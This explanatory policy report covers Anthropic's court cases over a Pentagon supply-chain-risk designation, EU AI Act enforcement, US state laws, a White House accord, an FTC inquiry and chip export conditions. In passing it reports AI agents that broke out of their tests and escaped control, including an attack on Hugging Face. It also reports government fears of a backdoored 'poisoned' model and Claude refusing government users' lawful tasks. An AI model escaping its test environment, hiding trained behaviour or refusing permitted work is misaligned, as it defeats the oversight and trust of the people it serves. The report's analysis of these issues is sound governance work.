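Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary injunction on 26 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from carrying out Trump's directive and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation. It left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and switch suppliers. In her reasons, Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential adversary, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026).

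On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the protection permanent. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, because Congress was worried about covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, in contract talks and in the press, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government's technical case also weakened during the lawsuit. A four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March contained the entire original justification. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it had no access to its models once the Pentagon had installed them, and the government did not dispute this. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might in future deliver a "poisoned" model, with hidden behaviour trained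 into it.

That danger is real, but it applies to any developer's model, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before deciding whether to install it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Hegseth also skipped steps that the law required. He told six congressional committees that no milder measure was available but did not discuss any alternatives. The rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result.

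Lin also found two constitutional violations. The government had denied Anthropic due process by acting on its accusations without first giving the company a chance to answer them. It had also punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance".

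Anthropic lost part of its case when Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

Lin's findings on the definition and the skipped steps look the strongest, because the Pentagon's documents support them. The free-speech finding is easier to attack, since Anthropic refused and criticized the Pentagon at almost the same time. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public statement and tied it to the contract term, so he might have punished a silent refusal too. Lin answered that Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years while officials praised it and gave it a high security clearance. Nobody called the company a supply-chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute.

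### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 exclusion separately in the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war.

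On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Because section 4713 covers "any person", the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. It did not have to show bad intent either. The majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, so Anthropic's reasons for shaping the model made no difference.

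Under this reading, Anthropic's safety training counted as evidence against it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. A model trained this way might also refuse something that the military lawfully needs. It could do so without Anthropic touching the model after delivery, so Anthropic's lack of access, which mattered so much in California, did not help it here.

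The majority cited Claude's refusal of tasks for government users on more than one occasion and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. Lin had examined what appear to be the same events and saw little trouble in them. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor had questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Even on Lin's account, a commander might have wondered for a while whether Anthropic would object.

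The D.C. Circuit also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, and had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

The Pentagon had not followed the law's procedure for hearing a supplier before excluding it. The majority called this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority's reason, which was that hearing the company first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This reasoning is worrying because it gives a supplier the least protection when the official has already made up his mind. Lin had refused to excuse the skipped steps under section 3252 on similar grounds.

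Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The majority's definition is so broad that it could cover a drone maker whose software prevents flights near airports, since the maker controls what its product does and the military may one day need to fly there. An agency would still have to find that excluding the drone maker was necessary and that milder measures would not work. But courts seldom question such findings in wartime, so limits on the power depend largely on the definition.

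The ruling also fits poorly with the condition Hegseth had set. He demanded that Anthropic remove two bans from a contract, but the majority relied heavily on how Anthropic trains Claude, which signing the contract would not have changed. Government lawyers told Lin that they feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights" (DoW is the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself). If so, Anthropic could have accepted every term Hegseth demanded and still posed the risk for which he excluded it. An enforcer should make sure that meeting its condition would remove the danger it complains of, because otherwise the other party has less reason to comply.

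### What each ruling controls

Both rulings can stand because the judges reviewed separate decisions under separate laws. Three weeks before it won in Washington, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit likewise distinguished Lin's reading of section 3252 rather than rejecting it.

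The wording of the laws only partly explains the conflicting rulings. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but the D.C. Circuit found neither, on largely the same facts. Only a higher court, or one of these two courts reversing its ruling, can resolve that conflict.

In practice, contractors face a narrower restriction than the one in Hegseth's post. Suppose a software company has one contract with the Pentagon and another with the Treasury, and also sells to banks. Lin's injunction protects the company's use of Claude in its work for the banks, and stops the Treasury from banning Claude merely because Trump ordered it. The Pentagon may still bar Claude from its own contract under section 4713.

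According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work, or certify that it is gone, only after a Pentagon contracting officer gives specific written direction. A news report does not create that duty. Contractors should prepare beforehand by checking their contracts and subcontracts for terms that require removal or certification, and by finding out where they use Claude, including inside software they buy from others. The Pentagon had already asked some contractors for certificates earlier in 2026.

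Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on what to do when their products already contained work done with Anthropic's help. A program that Claude helped write can run without Claude, so rewriting it would do little for security, and it would cost a lot. A contractor should ask the contracting officer for a written answer before rebuilding anything.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges ("en banc"). It argued that the panel had interpreted a law aimed at hostile foreigners so broadly that it could apply to every government contractor. It also objected to the lack of notice and to the rejection of its due-process and free-speech claims.

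The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the breadth of the new definition make his prediction plausible.

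In California, the government appealed the March injunction but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That appeal now matters little, because Lin's August judgment led to a permanent injunction. Other agencies could carry out Trump's directive again only if a higher court overturned the August judgment.

### How far a buyer should be able to go

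An army cannot make reliable plans if a supplier might withhold a function when soldiers need it. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, a commander facing an incoming missile might have had to call Anthropic first. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. His think tank, the America First Policy Institute, supports the Pentagon's position, and he filed a brief backing it, but any military customer would share the worry, whatever its politics.

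Anthropic does not dispute that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but the two disagree about what else it may do. A government that can punish a company for its contract terms, or for defending them in public, can silence the people who know most about what the technology gets wrong. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told Lin that the measures would discourage open professional debate about AI's dangers. Other suppliers may also keep quiet about limits they have built into their models. That would leave the military worse off, because it can plan around a limit only if it knows about it.

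The government's best reply is that ending its own contract would not have kept Claude out of its systems, because contractors build Claude into the products they sell to the government. This justifies some exclusion of subcontractors, but not banning Claude at the housing-finance regulator or stopping an arms company from using it for marketing.

The Pentagon could have protected itself with narrower measures. It could have ended its contract, barred Claude from systems in which a refusal might lead to deaths, and heard Anthropic's answer before extending the ban to contractors. It had time to do this, since it gave its own departments 180 days to remove Claude. That deadline also suggests that it did not fear immediate sabotage.

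### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused, but said that the contract also barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

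These limits sound like Anthropic's but depend more on existing rules. In the passages OpenAI published, the ban on directing weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy does not forbid autonomous weapons outright, so the contract may allow some uses that Anthropic's terms would have barred. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which should stop the Pentagon from loosening the limits later by changing its policy.

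OpenAI also said that it would run its own safety filters on the models. In a staff memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the filters as "safety theater", but he had just lost the business to a rival, so his opinion deserves less weight. If the filters work, OpenAI can block a military request while the model is running, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted this, so it is less likely to have excluded Anthropic only because it feared that a supplier might withhold a function. It may have cared more about who has the final word on what is allowed, and about not appearing to give in to a public refusal.

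### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic told the California court that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the claimed loss would have come from other customers leaving.

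Some of Anthropic's customers left or considered leaving. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

Anthropic's executives gave the estimate of billions for use in a lawsuit, though the government did not rebut it. The estimate assumed that all the measures applied, including Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. The March injunction took effect after a week, so those measures were in force for about five weeks. The remaining exclusion, under section 4713, affects much less of Anthropic's business, so the loss from it should be smaller.

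The August judgment gives no measured total for Anthropic's losses. Government lawyers cited reports from April and June of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the designation had not damaged its reputation. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company by then. Revenue growth also doesn't show how much more Anthropic would have sold without the dispute. Estimating that would require comparing its sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no Pentagon work, before and after February.

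## Fining a developer or closing a market to it

A regulator can fine a developer without being its customer, and can sometimes bar it from selling to anyone in the regulator's territory. The European Union can do both under its AI Act. American states can seek much smaller penalties, and the federal government has relied mostly on a voluntary accord and consumer-protection law. All of these measures call for more safeguards or more openness about existing ones.

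### The steps under the EU AI Act

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, on the European market, even if the company is American or Chinese. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. Its powers run from questions to a ban and a fine:

1. The developer has duties from the start. It must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents and reduce large-scale risks. These include loss of control and chemical or biological attacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in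 this group.
2. The AI Office requests information under Article 91, with a deadline and a warning about fines for misleading answers.
3. It evaluates the model itself under Article 92, if the answers are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk. It may bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. The Commission orders a correction under Article 93. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
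5. Under the same article, the Commission can restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
6. The Commission fines the developer under Article 101, after showing it the preliminary findings and hearing its reply. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can skip steps. It could fine a developer for a misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model, without restricting sales. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission has to check a model's release date before it acts.

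### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used only the power to request information.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

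Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office sends a simple request about certain AI products, the company may decline to answer, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. A model developer may not be free to decline, because Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine.

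In September the Commission began to speak publicly about its stronger powers. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman, was asked about OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of their tests, and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

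Employees can also report problems to the AI Office anonymously, and companies that build on someone else's model can file complaints about its developer, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers break-ins during tests. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing under real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply. A Commission official replied that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

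The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an escaped model can do as much damage as one on sale, but its legal basis looks weaker. The Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial, and these escapes were accidents. The Commission would have an easier case if a model already on sale in Europe were involved in an escape. Restricting sales would do little about a model used only internally, although a fine would still hurt its developer.

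### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For the largest developers, the limit is 3% of turnover.

Article 101 bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, not on run rate, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. The difference is large for a company that is growing fast. Three per cent of a $65 billion run rate is $1.95 billion. If Anthropic repeated its first-half revenue of $16.29 billion in the second half of 2026, the maximum fine based on that year would be about $980 million. A fine imposed before the end of 2026 would be based on 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller.

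These are also maximums, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

A rough calculation supports him. If a developer gets 15% of its revenue from the EU, the maximum fine equals a fifth of its yearly EU revenue, so losing that market for more than about ten weeks would cost it more than the fine. But a restriction on one model would cost less, because some customers would switch to the developer's other models.

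### Refusing the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives developers a recognised way to show they meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

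Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers dangerous models. It refused the parts about documentation and copyright, which it criticised as harmful to innovation.

The law still applies to both companies despite their refusals. Mätzler notes that the AI Office expects a developer that does not sign the Code to comply with the three chapters in some other way. This creates more work for the developer's lawyers, who have to explain its own methods. The Commission also warned in its guidelines that companies outside the Code might get more requests for information. If the Commission fines a developer, it must take commitments under the Code into account, so signing might reduce the fine.

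No public penalty against Meta or xAI can be traced to its refusal. The Commission had no power to fine anyone under these rules for the first year. It has not named the companies that received the August requests, so Meta and xAI may have been among them. But the second set of requests went to companies that had not published a summary or talked to the AI Office, and did not depend on whether they had signed.

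xAI's case is easy to misread, because in January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X, Musk's social network, over xAI's chatbot Grok. It concerned manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material, and the Commission opened it under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Signing the rest of the Code would not have prevented it.

Meta has not publicly faced comparable trouble under the AI Act. In October Virkkunen named it among the companies whose agents had escaped control, according to Punto Informatico, but the November questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed. So far, a serious incident has drawn more visible attention from the Commission than a refusal to sign. This could change if the Commission starts evaluating models, because it will know least about the developers that did not sign.

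### What American states can do

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, the New York law closely resembles the Californian one.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duties | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
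| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Enforcer | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

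Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly audits. With these, the state can compare a developer's own reports with an outsider's findings.

The penalties are small for these companies. Anthropic earned about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so $1 million was roughly 16 minutes of revenue. A state could allege many violations at once, but it would need a great many to approach the European maximum. Neither California nor New York can use these laws to order a dangerous model off the market.

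The laws make a developer's safety promises legally binding. If a developer's published framework says it will test every new model for hacking ability, the developer breaks the law by skipping a test. But the developer writes the framework itself, and may promise less if it expects a penalty for falling short.

States can also use older laws. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly violating consumer-protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Such laws can apply to conduct not mentioned in a framework, but the states have to show that the company misled or harmed consumers.

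### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

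Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The Accord names no common auditor or test method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so two companies could keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

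Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty, and the companies that stayed out have suffered no public consequence. The Accord is much shorter than the EU's Code, has no copyright chapter, and leaves the companies to work out the standards together. This made it easier to accept, which may be why Meta and xAI both signed it in full.

The government has since set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)), or by around the beginning of February. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026)).

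The first deadlines date from a meeting between officials and the signatories on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

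The deadlines are useful because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outside evaluators in, so the other signatories probably have more to do to meet them. The government has not said what it will do if a company misses a deadline. It could at least publish a list of who has met each one, which would need no new law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

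The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It took early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September.

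Two weeks later the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It wants marketing material and documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also reportedly plans to question top executives and send demands to other organisations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). By early December the FTC had announced no finding against either company.

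The law behind the inquiry forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Deception may be easier to prove than unfairness. If a company told customers that it tested its agents in isolation, but the agents could reach the internet, the FTC could compare the claim with the company's records. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers, and the known break-ins mostly hit companies and government websites.

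The same law could give the Accord some force. A company that publicly claims to have an external auditor but has none may be deceiving its customers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can get an order that forbids the conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

It is hard to predict whether the agency will go that far. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House task force, which works with the companies he is investigating. He has said that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. But the administration has mostly taken a hands-off approach to AI, and Ferguson has largely followed Trump's priorities.

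### How a rule for one company can weaken another's safety work

A regulator might set a safety standard only for a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model, for example into software that summarises doctors' notes, because that company knows how people will use the product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows with a mathematical model that such a standard can make the product less safe than having no rule.

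In their model, the regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then agree on how to split the revenue. The model maker brings the technology to safety level *m*, and the application company raises it to the final level *s*. In the simplest version, their profits are:

Model maker: δ*rs* − *c*₀*m*²

Application company: (1 − δ)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *m*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the model maker's share, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how quickly the cost of safety work rises. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

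In the table, *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the revenue is split equally. The floor of 0.49 and the pair of floors in the last row are the paper's own examples, and the other results follow from the same equations.

| Rule | Model maker's safety work | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Application company must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
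| Application company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model maker must reach 0.5 and application company 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25. If the model maker added nothing, the application company would still add only 0.25, and the model maker would lose revenue. With a floor of 0.49, the application company has to do all the missing work, and it does so because a tiny profit is better than none. The model maker saves its entire safety cost and loses very little revenue.

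In this example, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A floor above 0.5 increases safety, but the model maker does so little that the application company earns no profit. If both companies have suitable floors, each can invest knowing the other must do its part, and both earn more than they would without a rule.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue and costs have this quadratic form, some weak floor will backfire. They also solved 49,686 versions in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In these, a floor could again backfire when it was just below the level the companies would have reached anyway and applied mainly to the application company. Laufer cautions in a Fast Company Middle East essay, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that the model does not measure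 the effect of any existing law.

Several of its assumptions matter for real regulation. It assumes that customers will pay more for a safer product. If they cannot tell how safe a model is, the model maker may already be doing so little safety work that it has little to cut. It also assumes that the application company can make up for whatever safety work the model maker leaves out. A medical software company can add human review, but it may never find a dangerous behaviour hidden in the model. If it cannot make up for the missing work, it might refuse to buy the model, which would give the model maker a reason to keep investing in safety.

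The model also assumes that everyone obeys the floor, and it leaves out lawsuits and damage to the model maker's reputation. A real model maker sells to many industries, and neglecting safety for one would put its sales to the others at risk. But having more customers does not remove the problem. In an example with three application companies under the same floor, safety fell for two of them.

The result is therefore a good reason to check whom a rule leaves out, but weak evidence that any particular rule has backfired. The EU's Act sets duties at both levels. The EU has postponed many of the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027, while those for model makers already apply, which is the opposite of the dangerous arrangement. California and New York also regulate the model maker. A regulator that writes AI rules only for hospitals or banks has more reason to worry, and could require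 them to buy models only from developers that meet a safety standard.

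## Setting conditions on states that import AI chips

A government that controls the supply of AI chips can influence how the countries that import them build AI. The United States has this influence over most of the world because American companies design the leading AI chips, and US export rules also cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology. It has used this influence mainly to keep computing power away from China. It asks importers for more safeguards against theft, resale and use by certain foreigners, but hardly ever asks for safer AI models.

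### How a chip licence carries conditions

The exporter, usually a chip designer or server maker, applies for the licence to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The foreign buyer must give the exporter information and promises to pass on to BIS. BIS publishes its review policy for each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case, while under "case-by-case review" it presumes neither approval nor denial.

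In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip, and others up to roughly its speed, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for customers in China and Macau. This loosened a restriction, but BIS attached many conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out. The main ones are:

1. **Number.** The total computing power of a chip model sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received of that model. If Americans had received 600,000 H200s, China could get 300,000.
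2. **American supply.** The exports may not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
3. **End use.** The chips may not serve military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no such user may reach them remotely.
4. **Customers.** The exporter submits the buyer's know-your-customer procedures. It also lists remote users with a location or headquarters in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
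5. **Site security.** The exporter describes how the buyer physically protects the chips.
6. **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
7. **Inspection.** An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory must not have a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the sale except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and the exporter must then find another before it can use the case-by-case route. These rules are stricter than the arrangements between AI developers and their evaluators, some of whom have other business with the developer. But the laboratory only confirms that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims.

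Enforcing the conditions that apply after delivery, such as who uses the chips, depends largely on the Chinese buyer's word. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It can easily check Nvidia's American sales figures, but it will find it very hard to check who is using the chips in a server room in Shanghai.

Revoking an export licence does not bring back chips that have already arrived. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that an exporter cannot take back a chip or control its use after delivery, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. A government enforcing conditions should therefore approve chips in instalments, and release each instalment only after checking how the buyer used the previous one.

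The H200 rule also treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it wants the chips. BIS will consider an application for the company's data centre in Shanghai, but presumes denial for one in Malaysia. It also presumes denial for shipments to China from a third country, so the chips have to pass through the United States. The laboratory can test them there, and the government can collect the 25% share of H200 sales that President Trump announced in December 2025.

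### Why licences leave out model safety

None of the H200 conditions concerns the safety of the models that buyers train. A buyer could train a model that answers questions about biological weapons and still comply, as long as the chips' users were permitted. The term on model weights restricts who may receive a model, but not its capabilities. The two other main chip rules of 2026, one for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one for data centres abroad, contain no condition on model safety either.

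Egan and Heim cite Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who wanted the United States to sell its newest chips only to buyers that accept minimum safety standards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and proposes a "pause button" for AI training. Chips would have a built-in limit on the number of operations they can perform, or would stop working without a renewed permit. A worldwide register would track chips and their users, and governments would restrict exports and production.

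A fixed limit would soon become too generous, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a new model matches the previous best with fewer operations. They accept that the hardware is not ready and that the political will may be missing. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, so their view of the plan's feasibility is probably somewhat optimistic. The plan would also need nearly every chip-making country to take part, because buyers would otherwise look for chips without a limit.

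A simpler condition would need no new hardware. BIS could require a buyer to announce any training run above 10²⁶ operations and let an outside evaluator test the model, and could withhold the next instalment of chips if the buyer refused. The obstacle is probably political, because the US government still leaves testing by federal evaluators voluntary for American developers and would struggle to explain why it should be mandatory for a company in Abu Dhabi.

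### What the Gulf states accepted

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. American officials distrusted it in 2023 because of its ties to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both the US and China. G42's investment arm then sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

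In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about the secure and responsible development of AI. "Responsible" could cover the safety of models, but the concrete demands concerned security and China, and the public announcement named no test that a model had to pass.

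Microsoft brought chips into the UAE under later licences. It said in November 2025 that it had computing power there equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and that the US Commerce Department had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. Also in November, the department allowed G42 itself and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. These approvals set maximums, so they don't show how many chips arrived.

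The two governments had announced their AI partnership in May 2025, about six months earlier. If G42 could have used all 35,000 chips from the start, it lost about 158 million chip-hours during the wait, worth roughly $475 million at an illustrative rent of $3 per chip-hour. The real loss was probably much smaller, because G42 was still building the data centres that would house many of the chips. The negotiations covered investment as well as security. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Commerce approved the first sales under the partnership after the UAE had made plans for matching investments in the United States.

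In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of close partners, which gave approved buyers there easier access to many sensitive goods. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted certain buyers, as the table shows. These details come from the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Military and other sensitive goods under the new exception | Limits |
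|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
| G42 and its cloud business Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No end date |
| Everyone else | No | No | May ask BIS for approval; officials decide within 30 days |

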